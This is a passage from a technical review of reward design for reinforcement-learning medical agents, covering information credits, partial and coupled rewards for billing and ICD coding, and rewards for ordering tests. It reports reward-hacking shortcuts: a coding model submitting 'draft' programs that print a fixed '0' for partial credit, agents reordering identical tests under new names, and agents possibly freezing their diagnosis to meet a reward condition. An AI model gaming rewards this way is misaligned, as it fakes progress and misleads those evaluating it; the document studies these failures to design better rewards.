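The information credits for a whole rollout add up to something simple. Write H0 for the uncertainty at the start, H1 for the uncertainty after the first answer, and so on up to HT at the end:

(H0 − H1) + (H1 − H2) + … + (HT−1 − HT) = H0 − HT

H0 is the same for every rollout of a case, so it cancels when GRPO compares them, leaving a penalty of λ × HT on the uncertainty that remains when the model commits. The sum resembles the potential-based shaping of the previous section, but the potential does not return to zero at the end. The credit can therefore change which policy is best, and Murphy and Saenz do not claim that it leaves the best policy unchanged.

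The credit is called "dense" because the simulator calculates it for each question, but it is added to the reward for the whole dialogue. It therefore helps rollouts that end in greater certainty score higher than others in their group, but gives the algorithm no information about which question was responsible.

Reducing uncertainty about the diagnosis is also different from helping to choose the right action. Suppose a patient has one of two equally likely illnesses, and both require admission. A question that settles which one it is lowers the entropy by 0.69. At λ = 0.2, this earns 0.14, far more than the 0.03 deducted for asking, even though the answer doesn't change the action. Now suppose the patient is probably well but has a 5% chance of an emergency. A question that settles this lowers the entropy by only 0.20 on average and earns 0.04, yet the answer could save the patient's life.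 Murphy and Saenz acknowledge this problem and suggest rewarding questions for their chance of changing the best action, or for how much they reduce the expected loss from a wrong action.

The credit can also penalize a useful question. If the findings so far make one state 90% likely and a new finding lowers that to 50%, the entropy rises from 0.33 to 0.69. The model has learned that the obvious explanation may be wrong, but it loses 0.07 unless later answers resolve the uncertainty. Because the simulator computes the probabilities, a rollout also gets the credit even if the model then ignores what it has learned.

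### How much should information be worth?

In the dosing task, behaviour is sensitive to λ. A useful question lowers the entropy by about 0.33, which offsets the 0.03 penalty for asking only if λ is at least 0.09. Murphy and Saenz trained one policy at each of four settings. The oracle asked 3.0 questions on the same patients.

| Weight λ | Questions | Attempts with one question | Average reward | Utility of the action | Reward, high clotting risk |
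|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 2.8 | 74% | −0.022 | 0.061 | 0.396 |
| 0 (outcome only) | 1.4 | 91% | −0.012 | 0.030 | 0.627 |
| 0.03 | 1.2 | 93% | −0.010 | 0.027 | 0.825 |
| 0.1 | 2.7 | 62% | −0.036 | 0.044 | 0.556 |
| 0.2 | 4.1 | 31% | −0.091 | 0.032 | 0.446 |

As the calculation predicts, a weight of 0.03 did not prevent the collapse, 0.1 brought the number of questions close to the oracle's, and 0.2 made the model ask too many. But none of the trained policies chose better actions than the untrained model. Under the outcome reward alone, the average reward rose slightly, but by less than the deductions for questions fell.

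The last column could easily mislead. Outcome-only training greatly improved results for patients at high risk of clotting, and the policy that asked the fewest questions did best on them. Full-strength treatment is usually right for these patients, and in the conversations the outcome-only policy treated aggressively on little information. Average reward for the other 54 patients fell from about −0.07 to −0.08, even though the policy was penalized less for asking questions. A higher score in a high-risk group is therefore weak evidence of better judgement unless patients with the opposite risk also do well.

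In this task, the oracle beats the best fixed dose by only 0.075 per patient, whereas in diagnostics it beats the best fixed action by 0.161. A model can therefore learn to ask the right number of questions here and gain almost nothing from it.

### Starting from a model that already asks

Developers usually use supervised training to teach a model to imitate good examples before they use reinforcement learning. For refill triage, Murphy and Saenz first trained the model on 800 example conversations that followed the oracle or a safety checklist. It learned to ask 2.8 questions on average. Its reward on high-risk patients rose from 0.151 to 0.195, but its average reward fell from 0.386 to 0.318, largely because it investigated low-risk patients too thoroughly.

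Reinforcement learning with the outcome reward then raised the average to 0.431, cut the number of questions to 1.3 and reduced the high-risk reward to 0.032, far below that of the untrained model. Information credit only delayed the fall in high-risk reward, which was still 0.205 at an early checkpoint, when the outcome-only policy had already dropped to −0.007, but was down to 0.043 by the end. The decline did not show up in the lenient test of one success in 12 attempts, because every high-risk patient remained "supported" throughout. The exact figures are uncertain because there were only seven high-risk patients and one run per method, but the loss is large and occurred with both rewards.

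Reinforcement learning did not reliably fill a gap in the examples. When Murphy and Saenz removed every high-risk patient from the diagnostics examples, the model never proposed emergency treatment, so training had nothing to reinforce. When they kept 30% of these patients, the model proposed the treatment in 21% of attempts but still averaged −0.285 on 14 high-risk test patients. Training with information credit raised the average to 0.092, but the share of these test patients for whom the model matched the oracle at least once fell from 100% to 14%. The model avoided the worst outcomes, probably by choosing intermediate actions, and averaged only 1.4 questions in these cases.

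None of these experiments used a coupled reward. The model asks questions and acts without ever naming a disease or a level of severity, so credit for the action could not depend on getting either right. Requiring the model to state the severity first might not stop the shortcut. Of the 60 diagnostics patients, 35 were moderately ill, so a policy that called everyone moderately ill without asking anything would be right 58% of the time and could still receive credit for the action in those cases.

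### Does the same thing happen elsewhere?

The nearest independent test comes from *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (Zou, Chen and colleagues, 2026). One of its tasks is MediQ, in which a model questions a simulated patient before choosing among possible answers to a medical question. When only the final answer was rewarded, the reward rose as training went on, but the model's questions did not bring out more new facts.

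They then replaced every answer from the patient with "Unknown". This lowered the model's score from 41.25 to 30.5 before training and from 61.0 to 55.5 after training, about half the drop. The trained model therefore scored higher without the patient's answers than the untrained model did with them. Some of this may be a real improvement in reasoning from the opening description, which is no fault when the description is sufficient. But the trained model also kept to its first judgement more consistently, with a measure of this rising from 78.7 to 92.8. The experiment measures how much the answers matter, not how many questions the model asks, so it is better evidence for a shortcut than for one-question collapse.

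Zou and colleagues explain the result by two weaknesses that sustain each other. A model that makes poor use of the answers it receives gains little from a good question, so rewarding only the final decision barely reinforces good questions. Asking poor questions also gives the model little practice in using evidence. To test the first part of this explanation, they kept the questions and answers fixed and had a stronger model draw the conclusions. The reward then depended much more on how informative the questions were.

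Their remedy shifts credit from one step to another within a rollout. A question gets a positive mark if the patient reveals something new and a negative one if not, and a fuller version also marks each update of the model's beliefs by whether it moved towards the truth. Unlike the credit that Murphy and Saenz used, these marks indicate which step to reinforce. On MediQ, marking the questions alone raised one 7-billion-parameter model's score from 50.5 to 57.25, and marking both raised it to 61.25. (These scores are not comparable with those of the blanking experiment, where the model trained on outcomes reached 61.0.) Marking the questions raised a second model's score from 63.5 to 71.75, but marking the belief updates as well brought no further gain.

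In *PCQC*, Li, Wan and colleagues (2026) found that conversations grew longer rather than shrinking. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to question a simulated patient and rewarded it according to whether its final diagnosis was correct. Over four sets of test cases, outcome-only GRPO raised average accuracy from 49.5% to 58.7% and the number of questions from 1.5 to 2.3. The starting point may partly explain the increase, since this model asked few questions before training and had room to ask more, but the penalty for asking may matter more. Murphy and Saenz subtracted 0.03 from the reward for each question, whereas Li, Wan and colleagues describe a reward that depends on the diagnosis, which an extra question would not itself reduce.

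Some penalty for ordering tests is still hard to avoid. Peng, Cai and colleagues (2026) point out in *CDPR* that rewarding only the diagnosis gives a model that orders many unnecessary tests the same score as one that needs only a few. They therefore subtract penalties for the number of tests, their cost and requests that the hospital cannot fulfil. It is difficult to set penalties that discourage waste without rewarding the model for stopping too early.

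Language models can ask too many questions. In *CLIMB* (2026), a test of conversations with patients who may have several conditions at once, GPT-5.6 could stop at any point but asked all 20 permitted questions in 334 of 336 consultations. Each question yielded 0.26 to 0.27 bits of information about the diagnosis, compared with 0.42 to 0.53 for those of a simple decision tree (one bit is enough to decide between two equally likely possibilities). Reinforcement learning does not always shorten consultations. *ResidencyRL* (2026) describes an agent that held longer ones after training in simulated clinics. Its accuracy on another set of 215 cases was 85.6%, compared with 81.4% for the original model, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

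### Judging a question by the right answer

The number of questions is therefore a poor measure of how well a model investigates, and several groups have tried to reward the value of each question instead. In the method of Li, Wan and colleagues, the model proposes four possible questions at the same point in a conversation. The simulated patient answers all four, and a second model estimates how probable the correct diagnosis is after each answer. A question gets positive credit if it makes the correct diagnosis more probable than the average across the four, and negative credit otherwise. The conversation then continues with only one of the questions.

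This avoids one fault of the entropy credit, because an answer that makes the model certain of the wrong disease now earns less. It also raised average accuracy to 63.1%, while the model asked an average of 1.5 questions, as few as before training. The averages come from three training runs, and the gain over outcome-only GRPO varied from 0.2 points on one set of cases to more than 6 on another. During training, the method needs the complete patient record to answer questions that the model never asks.

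Other versions define a good question differently. *ProMed* (2025) counts the new facts a question brings out, weighted by importance, and *MedAction* (2026) credits a test only if the model's leading diagnosis is no further from the truth afterwards. It is also unclear whether to credit each step or the whole rollout. *C-MIG* (2026), which studies looking up medical documents rather than questioning patients, found whole-rollout credit better in all four comparisons, because the gain from a single step was small and erratic. The difference was between 0.2 and 1.3 points in three comparisons and 23 points in the fourth, which suggests that training with step-by-step credit broke down in that case. *PCQC* may get steadier credit for single questions because it compares several questions at the same point in a conversation.

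Li, Shung and Stadie provide some evidence in *Learning What Matters* on what such credit should encourage. They argue that rewarding accuracy alone makes models collect information indiscriminately, the opposite of what Murphy and Saenz observed, but none of the policies whose evidence-gathering they compare was trained that way. More usefully, they gave the evidence collected by different policies to the same strong model, GPT-5.1, and asked it for the diagnosis, so any difference in accuracy had to come from the evidence. Across 324 attempts to diagnose rare diseases, the share of decisive findings among those collected predicted a correct diagnosis, while the total amount of information was a weaker predictor and not statistically significant.

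Rewarding decisive findings did not help with every disease. Li, Shung and Stadie trained a 32-billion-parameter model this way on common abdominal illnesses. Of all the models they compared, it was the most accurate on inflammation of the gallbladder, where a scan can settle the diagnosis. It was the least accurate on pancreatitis, at 35%, which doctors diagnose from a combination of pain, blood tests and imaging.

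## Does partial credit help when it is not tied to the diagnosis?

A reward can also give partial credit within the final answer. *Reinforcement Learning for Out-of-Distribution Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compared three rewards for training DRG-Sapphire, a model that assigns billing codes to hospital stays. Two gave credit for partly correct codes, and the third did not.

### A billing code with two parts

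Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, pays hospitals by diagnosis-related group (DRG). Each stay gets exactly one of more than 700 codes, based first on the principal diagnosis (the main reason for the admission), or on the principal procedure if the stay was surgical, and then on the patient's other illnesses. An illness that makes care more demanding counts as a complication or comorbidity (CC). A more serious one counts as a major complication or comorbidity (MCC) and affects the payment more. In one published example, a patient had chest pain and an electrocardiogram that suggested a heart attack, but the coronary arteries were normal and the diagnosis was inflammation of the heart muscle and the sac around it. The model chose the code "other circulatory system diagnoses with CC".

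In the earlier notation, D is 1 when the code has the right principal diagnosis or procedure. M now stands for the right complication level, which is closer to severity than to management. Unlike in real diagnosis, the model has to pick out the diagnosis from a discharge summary that doctors wrote after working out what was wrong.

| Answer | Dense reward | Balanced reward | Strict reward |
|---|---|---|---|
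| Full match | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Principal diagnosis only | 1.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Complication level only | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Invalid code | −1.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The strict reward is all-or-nothing and gives 0 to a valid code with neither part right. The dense reward apparently gives such a code −0.5, the score the researchers used to identify their hardest cases. Apart from that deduction, the dense and balanced rewards are additive, because the two partial credits add up to 2.

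### Small differences between single training runs

For this comparison, the researchers taught Qwen2.5-7B the task from 2,362 worked examples and then ran GRPO with eight rollouts per case. The table shows percentages for 26,244 test cases. The last three rows follow from the first three by subtraction, assuming that a code is a full match exactly when both parts are right.

| Result | Dense | Balanced | Strict |
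|---|---|---|---|
| Full code right | 38.5 | 38.1 | 40.1 |
| Principal diagnosis right | 52.5 | 52.1 | 52.8 |
| Complication level right | 47.8 | 48.2 | 47.6 |
| Diagnosis right, level wrong | 14.0 | 14.0 | 12.7 |
| Level right, diagnosis wrong | 9.3 | 10.1 | 7.5 |
| Both wrong | 38.2 | 37.8 | 39.7 |

The strict reward produced the most correct codes, even though it leaves more groups without a learning signal. Rewarding the diagnosis and the complication level separately did not clearly improve either.

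Wang, Wu and colleagues suggest that partial credit made the policy settle too early on signals that were easy to earn, at the expense of the full code. The table allows a simpler explanation, in which the policy need not have got stuck. The dense reward scores the policies from dense and strict training almost equally, so it gave training little push from one toward the other. Compared with strict training, dense training led to 3.1 points more half-right answers, 1.6 points fewer full matches and 1.5 points fewer complete misses. These differences almost cancel under the dense reward, which, leaving invalid codes aside, averages 0.836 per case for the model trained on it and 0.832 for the model trained on the strict reward.

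Partial credit can lead a model to settle for the easier reward, as happened in a programming experiment in *Agnostics* (2025). Programs that ran without an error but printed the wrong output earned a reward of 0.2, and programs that passed every test earned 1. During training, the partial reward rose faster than the full one. The model often wrote that it was giving a "draft" and then submitted a program that ignored the problem, for instance by printing a fixed "0". It solved fewer problems than the comparison model.

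The equivalent for billing would be to attach the most common complication level to any code. DRG-Sapphire's results show little sign of this, since the densely trained model had the right complication level only 20% of the time when it had the wrong diagnosis. One likely reason is that codes divide complications differently. Some only distinguish stays with an MCC from stays without one, so choosing the wrong diagnosis can make the right level unavailable.

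The difference between the rewards may also be partly chance. Each accuracy figure averages eight "runs", but these are eight answers per case from the same trained model, and the researchers report no repeated training. With so many test cases, the standard error of a difference between two models is about 0.4 points, so the 1.6-point lead is probably real for these two models. Training again with the same reward might still change the result by as much. In the programming experiments described earlier, Chambon and colleagues needed a difference of about 2 points to tell single runs of a 7B model apart, although they tested on far fewer problems. Other changes to DRG-Sapphire's training had similar effects. With the dense reward, a different way of averaging over answer length also reached 40.1%, and leaving out the hardest cases reached 40.4%.

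The experiments on the full data set of 236,192 stays support the strict reward less strongly. In these experiments, the researchers combined the strict reward with the new length averaging and compared the combination with plain GRPO, which had used the dense reward in the smaller experiments. The combination was 0.5 points ahead in one comparison, 0.1 ahead in another and 0.5 behind in a third, which included little reinforcement learning. It led consistently only when the researchers also phased out the penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point, and its lead was then 0.5 to 1.1 points across four comparisons.

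### The missing coupled reward

None of the three rewards is coupled. A coupled version would give 2 for a full match, 1.5 for the diagnosis alone and 0 for the complication level alone.

Suppose the correct code for a hospital stay is heart failure with MCC, and the policy gives four answers, none of them fully correct. The table shows the advantage GRPO would assign to each.

| Answer | Dense | Balanced | Strict | Coupled |
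|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure with CC | +1.51 | +1.00 | 0 | +1.73 |
| Pneumonia with MCC | +0.30 | +1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Kidney failure with CC | −0.90 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |
| Chest pain | −0.90 | −1.00 | 0 | −0.58 |

The balanced reward reinforces pneumonia as strongly as heart failure, and even the dense reward reinforces it slightly. The strict reward gives no learning signal for this group. Only the coupled reward reinforces the correct diagnosis and discourages all the others.

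Training with the coupled reward would show which kind of partial credit lowers accuracy, if any does. If accuracy drops because of credit for the complication level after a wrong diagnosis, the coupled reward should match the strict one. If credit for any half-right code lowers accuracy, the coupled reward should do no better than the dense one. For a fair comparison, the dense reward would have to give 0 for a valid code with neither part right. Each reward would also need several training runs, since the expected difference is only a point or two.

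The existing results give some reason to expect the coupled reward to perform more like the dense one. Coupling would keep the credit for correct diagnoses with the wrong complication level, which averaged about 0.21 per case in the densely trained model's answers. It would remove only the credit for correct levels with the wrong diagnosis, which averaged 0.05.

### Answering first and reasoning afterwards

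Some answers in the training examples began with the code and others with the reasoning. During GRPO the policy often converged on giving the code first. To reverse the order, the researchers deducted 0.5 from the reward whenever a code appeared in the first 50 tokens, and accuracy fell from 38.5% to 35.5%. They also rebuilt the examples so that the model would weigh three candidate codes before choosing one, and accuracy fell to 30.2%.

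Wang, Wu and colleagues think answering directly makes better use of knowledge the model cannot easily put into words. Errors in the training examples could also explain the result. The researchers created the examples by giving Qwen2.5-7B each record with its correct code and asking it to reason as if it did not know the code. An expert found that the examples followed a sensible order but frequently contained factual errors, such as the wrong complication status for a condition. A model trained on such examples may be misled by its own mistakes if it writes its reasoning before its answer.

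Reasoning first did have one advantage. The model produced the correct code at least once in eight attempts in 52.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for the baseline, although it chose that code less consistently.

*Med-R1* (2025), a model that answers questions about medical images, similarly did better on familiar tasks when it was trained without written reasoning. The order of the code and the explanation also matters to readers. Four physicians gave DRG-Sapphire's explanations for 30 cases a median rating of 4 out of 5 for both helpfulness and accuracy. But when the model writes the code first, the explanation cannot have produced it, so a convincing explanation is weak evidence of how the model reached the code.

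### How much depends on earlier training

The choice of reward mattered far less than what the model had learned beforehand. Without supervised training, the Qwen2.5 models quickly adopted the required format under GRPO but failed to produce correct codes. After supervised training on 2,362 examples, plain GRPO reached 38.5%, and after training on half of the full data set, or about 118,000 examples, it reached 52.8%. That is roughly 2.5 points for each doubling of the examples, more than the gap between the strict and dense rewards, although the two experiments also differed in the length of supervised training and the amount of reinforcement learning. The best version reached 54.8%, slightly ahead of the 53.9% of an earlier classifier that gave no reasons.

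GRPO still helped, mainly by making the model more consistent at giving answers it could already find. In the experiment with half the data, it raised accuracy from 44.6% to 52.8%. But the model also became less likely to find unusual answers, and the share of cases with at least one correct code in eight attempts fell from 75.3% to 64.2%.

*Can Post-Training Turn LLMs into Good Medical Coders?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports the same dependence on supervised training in a related task. The task is to list every International Classification of Diseases (ICD) code that applies to a hospital stay, so an answer can be partly right. The reward was F1, which combines the share of listed codes that are correct with the share of correct codes that the model lists. With the 50 most common codes, a 4-billion-parameter model scored 18.2 out of 100 with the best prompting method, 72.6 after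 supervised training and 73.6 after GRPO. With the full set of codes, GRPO raised the score more, from 45.8 to 56.5.

Partial credit also works here without being tied to the diagnosis. Under F1, each correct code earns some credit even if others are wrong, but wrong codes lower the score, so the model cannot gain by listing every code. Wang, Li and colleagues did not compare F1 with a stricter reward, so their results do not show whether partial credit was necessary.

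### When a wrong parent already blocks the credit

ICD codes form a hierarchy in which chapters contain categories and categories contain full codes. In a fully nested hierarchy, rewarding a full code only when its category is also right is redundant, because each code belongs to only one category and a model cannot get the code right and the category wrong. If D is 1 when the category is right and M is 1 when the full code is right, then (1 − D)M is always 0, and the additive reward aD + bM equals the coupled reward aD + bDM.

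In *Reasoning for Hierarchical Text Classification*, Jiang, Sun and Goetz (2025) made the most direct comparison of rewards for nested labels. They trained models to place patents in one of 8 sections, then one of 117 classes, then one of 500 subclasses. Their additive reward weighted each level by the logarithm of its number of categories, giving about 0.16 for the section, 0.36 for the class and 0.48 for the subclass. The alternative rewarded only a correct subclass. Jiang and colleagues note that a model that gets the section wrong already tends to lose the credit for the levels below.

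The additive and subclass-only rewards gave almost the same results. Qwen2.5-7B placed 59.9% of US patents in the right subclass with the additive reward and 59.7% with the other. Across two models, two test sets and all three levels, accuracy differed by at most 0.8 points between the rewards. Omitting the initial supervised training lowered Qwen's subclass accuracy by 9.4 points, so here too the choice of reward had a much smaller effect. The experiment does not test coupling, because both rewards already give no credit for a correct subclass in the wrong section.

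In *DeepICD-R1*, Röhr, Steffek and colleagues (2026) trained models to predict a diagnosis code from a patient's admission notes, using a hierarchical reward that gives credit for the chapter, category and full code. They report consistent gains in accuracy from combining this reward with supervised training on more than 90,000 examples of reasoning.

Diagnoses that are close in the hierarchy may not be clinically similar, though. The ICD puts heart attacks, pulmonary embolism and aortic dissection in its chapter on circulatory diseases, and acid reflux in another. Mistaking a dissection for a heart attack therefore earns credit for the chapter, even though treating one as the other is dangerous.

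Credit for shared parents can also give a fairly high score to a model that cannot tell subcategories apart. *GHiML* (2026), a paper on classifying seabed images, examines a version of F1 that adds every label's ancestors before scoring. Under this score, a model that names all three subcategories of a parent when only one is correct gets 0.67, compared with 0.5 under ordinary F1. Picking one of the three at random also averages 0.67, because a wrong pick still shares the parent.

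Credit for a correct but general answer can be useful. *Specificity-aware reinforcement learning for fine-grained open-world classification* (2026) trained models to name what an image shows. A reward that credited only sufficiently specific labels performed worst, behind variants that also credited correct but less specific ones. This supports rewarding a correct upstream answer even when the details are missing, as the aD term does. The less specific labels were still true, however, whereas "pneumonia with MCC" is a false answer with one correct part.

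Other systems build the dependence on the parent into the task. *Graph-Constrained Policy Learning for Extreme Clinical Code Prediction* (2026) trains a model to move down the ICD hierarchy one level at a time, with each choice taking the earlier ones into account. The model learns from demonstrations of correct paths, so it needs no reward to enforce the order. *From Codebase to Culprit (C2C)* (2026) comes closer to a coupled reward. It trains separate agents to find the file, function and line that contain a software fault, and applies a reward conditionally at each level. These labels are also nested, since a function belongs to a particular file. The paper compares its rewards with a sparse reward rather than an additive one.

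Graded credit for the diagnosis makes coupling harder to define, because the diagnosis is no longer simply right or wrong. For such cases, *What Broke & Why* multiplies the secondary rewards by f × σ(f), where f is the F1 score of the main answer and σ is the logistic function, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The multiplier is 0 when f is 0, 0.31 when f is 0.5 and 0.73 when f is 1. If a checker gave "heart attack" half marks for a patient with a dissection because both are circulatory diseases, good management would still earn 43% of the credit it would earn after the correct diagnosis.

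## Should a test earn credit only when it improves the diagnosis?

The billing models could read everything they needed in the discharge summary. A model that has to find the evidence itself, which developers call an agent, starts with little more than the patient's complaint. It orders tests, reads the results and sometimes searches the medical literature before making a diagnosis. Because the tests come before the diagnosis, credit for an earlier step would now depend on a later one. Should a test earn anything if the diagnosis that follows it is wrong, or no better than before?

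### Guessing and ordering everything

Some agents guess a diagnosis after hardly any examinations or tests. In *TrustMed-RL*, GPT-4o diagnosed 37.9% of 2,500 rare-disease cases correctly, but it obtained at least half of the available test findings and then diagnosed correctly in only 25.7% of cases. For an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model without medical training, the figures were 16.3% and 6.6%, so it gave more than half of its correct answers with less than half of the available findings.

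Other agents order tests indiscriminately. On one set of hospital cases, Peng and colleagues found that the medical model Huatuo-o1-8B ordered 8.4 tests per case and got 12.4% of the diagnoses right, while GPT-5.4 ordered 2.2 and got 42.9% right. The comparison shows that a diagnosis made after few tests is not always a guess, but it does not show that extra tests do harm, because the models differ in many other ways.

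Penalizing each test discourages waste, but Li, Shung and Stadie object that the reward used by Bani-Harouni and colleagues, which includes such a penalty, gives the agent no feedback on the quality of its evidence. That agent also chooses from a fixed menu of tests and a fixed list of diseases, which makes waste easier to limit. Penalties can also make a model stop testing too early, as in the simulated clinics. Rewarding tests can lead a model to order too many, so the designs below try to reward only tests worth ordering.

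### How MedAction decides which tests count

*MedAction* turns 2,896 published case reports into simulated patients. The agent receives the complaint, the history and the physical examination. It then has up to eight turns. On each turn, it may order one test and must state its current best diagnosis and whether to continue. The simulator returns the test result if the case report contains it and "unavailable" otherwise. Because the agent names a diagnosis on every turn, the training program can track how each result changes the diagnosis.

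The diagnosis reward is 1 if the checker accepts the final diagnosis and 0 otherwise. A second reward could measure the overlap between the tests the agent ordered and the tests in the case report, calculated as Fan and colleagues did for medication lists (items in both lists divided by items in either). An agent that maximizes this overlap learns to reproduce the report's list of tests, which is a poor guide to what the patient needed. The list can include redundant tests and tests that doctors ordered to manage the illness, and it leaves out many routine tests that would have been reasonable.

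*MedAction* keeps the overlap and adds a condition. It finds the agent's diagnosis and the correct one in PrimeKG, a graph of medical knowledge, and counts the links on the shortest path between them. The paper calls this number disease trajectory consistency (DTC), though it is a distance: zero means that the agent has the right disease. Let DTC(t) be the distance when the agent orders a test and DTC(t+1) the distance on the next turn, after the result. The test counts only if

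DTC(t) − DTC(t+1) ≥ 0

and the test reward is the number of counted tests that appear in the report, divided by the number of tests in either list.

Suppose the report on the patient with the torn aorta lists five tests: an electrocardiogram, troponin, a chest X-ray, an ultrasound of the heart and a CT scan. The agent suspects a dissection and orders the electrocardiogram, which leads it to change its diagnosis to a heart attack. It then orders a chest X-ray, which changes nothing, a blood test that isn't in the report, and the CT scan, which brings it back to dissection. Three of its four tests are in the report and the two lists together contain six different tests, so the plain overlap is 3/6, or 0.50. Under the condition, the electrocardiogram no longer counts because the agent switched from the correct diagnosis to a wrong one after it. The chest X-ray and CT scan still count, so the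 reward falls to 2/6, or 0.33. Without the unlisted blood test, the reward would have been 2/5, or 0.40, so an undocumented test lowers the reward slightly even though it carries no explicit penalty.

The agent earns credit for the X-ray even though it learned nothing from it. The researchers considered giving credit only when a test improved the diagnosis, but decided against it because an agent that identifies the right disease early cannot improve its diagnosis any further. They also feared that such a rule would encourage the agent to keep switching diagnoses to show more improvement.

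The complete reward is

diagnosis + min(test reward, 0.4) − 0.02 × repetition + 0.1 × format

where the repetition term discourages a trick that appeared during training, ordering the same test again under another name. In the terms used earlier, this is an additive reward, since an agent with the wrong final diagnosis can still collect up to 0.4 for its tests. That is easier to defend here than paying for treatment after a wrong diagnosis. A CT scan can be the right test even if the agent misreads it, and credit for the scan gives the policy something to learn from when every rollout misses the disease.

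The researchers compared two ways of keeping the test reward small. One multiplied it by a constant (0.1, 0.5 or 1), and the other capped it at a ceiling (0.2 or 0.4). The multiplier did not depend on the diagnosis, so neither version was a coupled reward. The ceiling of 0.4 gave the best accuracy on MedR-Bench, a public set of test cases, though the paper reports no figures for the alternatives. One possible reason is that when all rollouts of a case have the wrong diagnosis and differ only in their tests, GRPO cancels a constant multiplier, just as it cancelled the size of the capped bonus. A ceiling still has an effect because all rollouts that reach it get the same test reward. The average case lists 5.4 tests, so three counted tests are usually enough to reach 0.4, after which further tests earn nothing.

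### What the condition changed

The researchers trained Qwen3.5-27B with each version of the test reward. The table shows its accuracy on MedR-Bench and on 300 harder cases of rare disease, and how, at the end of training, its stated diagnosis changed after each test. The "unchanged" column is calculated by subtraction from the other two.

| Test reward | MedR-Bench | Rare diseases | Diagnosis closer | Unchanged | Farther away |
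|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69% | 64% | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Overlap | 75% | 73% | 34.7% | 50.1% | 15.2% |
| Overlap with condition | 77% | 73% | 35.1% | 60.3% | 4.6% |

Supervised training had brought the model to 55% on MedR-Bench before reinforcement learning. The diagnosis reward alone raised this by 14 points and the plain overlap reward by another 6, so rewarding tests helped even though the target list was flawed. The condition added 2 points on one set and none on the other. The final model's accuracy varied by about 2.4 points (one standard deviation) over three runs, so these results do not show that the condition makes diagnoses more accurate. The researchers also chose the ceiling of 0.4 based on its results on MedR-Bench, so the scores on that set are slightly inflated.

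The fall from 15.2% to 4.6% is too large to dismiss, but it has two possible explanations. The agent may have learned to order less misleading tests and read their results better, or it may have learned to keep its diagnosis. An agent that never changes its answer always meets the condition, because its diagnosis never moves further from the truth. The share of tests that brought the diagnosis closer to the truth hardly changed, and almost all of the reduction in harmful changes was matched by an increase in tests that produced no change. That fits the second explanation at least as well as the first. Accuracy did not fall on these cases, even if the agent became less likely to change its diagnosis. Replacing the test results with "unknown", as Zou and colleagues did with patients' answers, would show how much the agent still relies on them.

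The same distance may be more useful for choosing training examples. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers discarded turns after which a teacher model's diagnosis was further from the truth, and turns whose tests were unrelated to the next change in diagnosis. With this filter, a 9-billion-parameter model reached 69% after reinforcement learning, compared with 64% when they filtered only by the final diagnosis. For the 27-billion-parameter model, the difference was 2 points.

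During development, the agent found shortcuts in testing in two ways. Without a small bonus for varied behaviour, it ordered the same common panels for every patient. When the researchers gave partial credit for tests or diagnoses that resembled the right ones, it ordered tests with similar names but different uses, or settled on a wrong disease in the right organ system. Basing credit on the ICD hierarchy carries the same risk, because heart attack and dissection share credit.

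### Paying for evidence only after a correct diagnosis

*TrustMed-RL* gives the agent nothing for a test as such. Its simulated patients come from published rare-disease cases with images, and the agent can choose among 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments. Ordering an image does not count as evidence. The agent must also send it to the right department and receive the specialist's report. If c is the share of the case's image records for which it has obtained a report, a diagnosis earns

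D × (0.10 + 0.90 × √c)

A correct diagnosis earns 0.10 without any reports, 0.55 with a quarter of them and 1 with all of them. This is the coupled formula aD + bDM with √c in place of M, where c is the fraction of reports, except that the dependent step now comes before the diagnosis. The square root makes the early reports worth the most, so in a case with four images, the first report adds 0.45 and the last adds 0.12.

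When reward depends on a correct diagnosis, an agent that reaches a wrong one earns nothing for the evidence it gathered, however well it chose that evidence. This hurts training on hard cases. Late in training, about 32% of the groups of nine rollouts contained no correct diagnosis, and in those groups the reward did nothing to encourage a fuller workup.

A separate rule penalizes blind guesses. A wrong diagnosis scores −0.05 if the agent did no workup and 0 if it did some. The agent can escape the penalty with a single request, even one that the simulator rejects. The rule does avoid a distortion described in earlier sections. If eight of nine rollouts score 0 and one scores −0.05, ordinary GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of −2.83, the same as if it had scored −1. *TrustMed-RL* never divides by less than 0.125, so the advantage is only −0.36.

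The strictest condition applies to training cases in which the simulator replaces the image the agent ordered with one of a different type or of another part of the body. The agent should notice and hand the case to a clinician. It earns 0.90 for doing so if it names the fault correctly and 0.65 if it does not. If it accepts the image and makes a diagnosis, it gets −0.10, even if the diagnosis is correct. It also loses 0.10 for a false alarm.

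The table compares the 8-billion-parameter model before and after reinforcement learning.

| Measure | Supervised training only | After reinforcement learning | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 24.7% | 37.1% | 37.9% |
| Correct, with at least half the test findings | 18.8% | 32.5% | 25.7% |
| Share of test findings obtained | 57.1% | 73.2% | 53.5% |
| Workup turns per case | 10.2 | 17.8 | 10.9 |
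| Actions that revealed something new | 7.7 | 8.5 | 6.9 |
| Noticed the wrong type of image | 92.2% | 82.2% | 95.4% |
| Noticed the wrong body part | 73.3% | 52.6% | 85.7% |
| False alarms | 3.9% | 2.2% | 6.4% |

The trained model guesses less. When scoring also requires half the findings, it loses 12% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 24% before training. But the reward doesn't penalize tests, and the agent now uses 7.6 more workup turns per case, while only 0.8 more of its actions reveal anything new. It is also unknown how much of the accuracy gain comes from the evidence term, because none of the ablations remove it. They vary the choice of training cases, the turn limits and how credit is assigned to individual steps.

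The model got worse at detecting swapped images despite the penalty. It also raised fewer false alarms, so it seems to have become more willing to accept images in general. The researchers suspect that training on both kinds of swap together taught the model too little about each. They also warn that the comparison is less exact because a model that orders different tests is shown different swapped images.

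Format errors matter more in these long conversations than in a single answer. *TrustMed-RL* deducts 0.01 at the step where the agent issues an invalid command and leaves the rest of the reward unchanged. Late in training, the agent issued 8.65 invalid commands per 100 turns and took about 22 turns per case. If the errors were independent, 86% of its conversations would contain at least one, so a rule that cancelled the whole reward after any format error would remove most of the credit for correct diagnoses.

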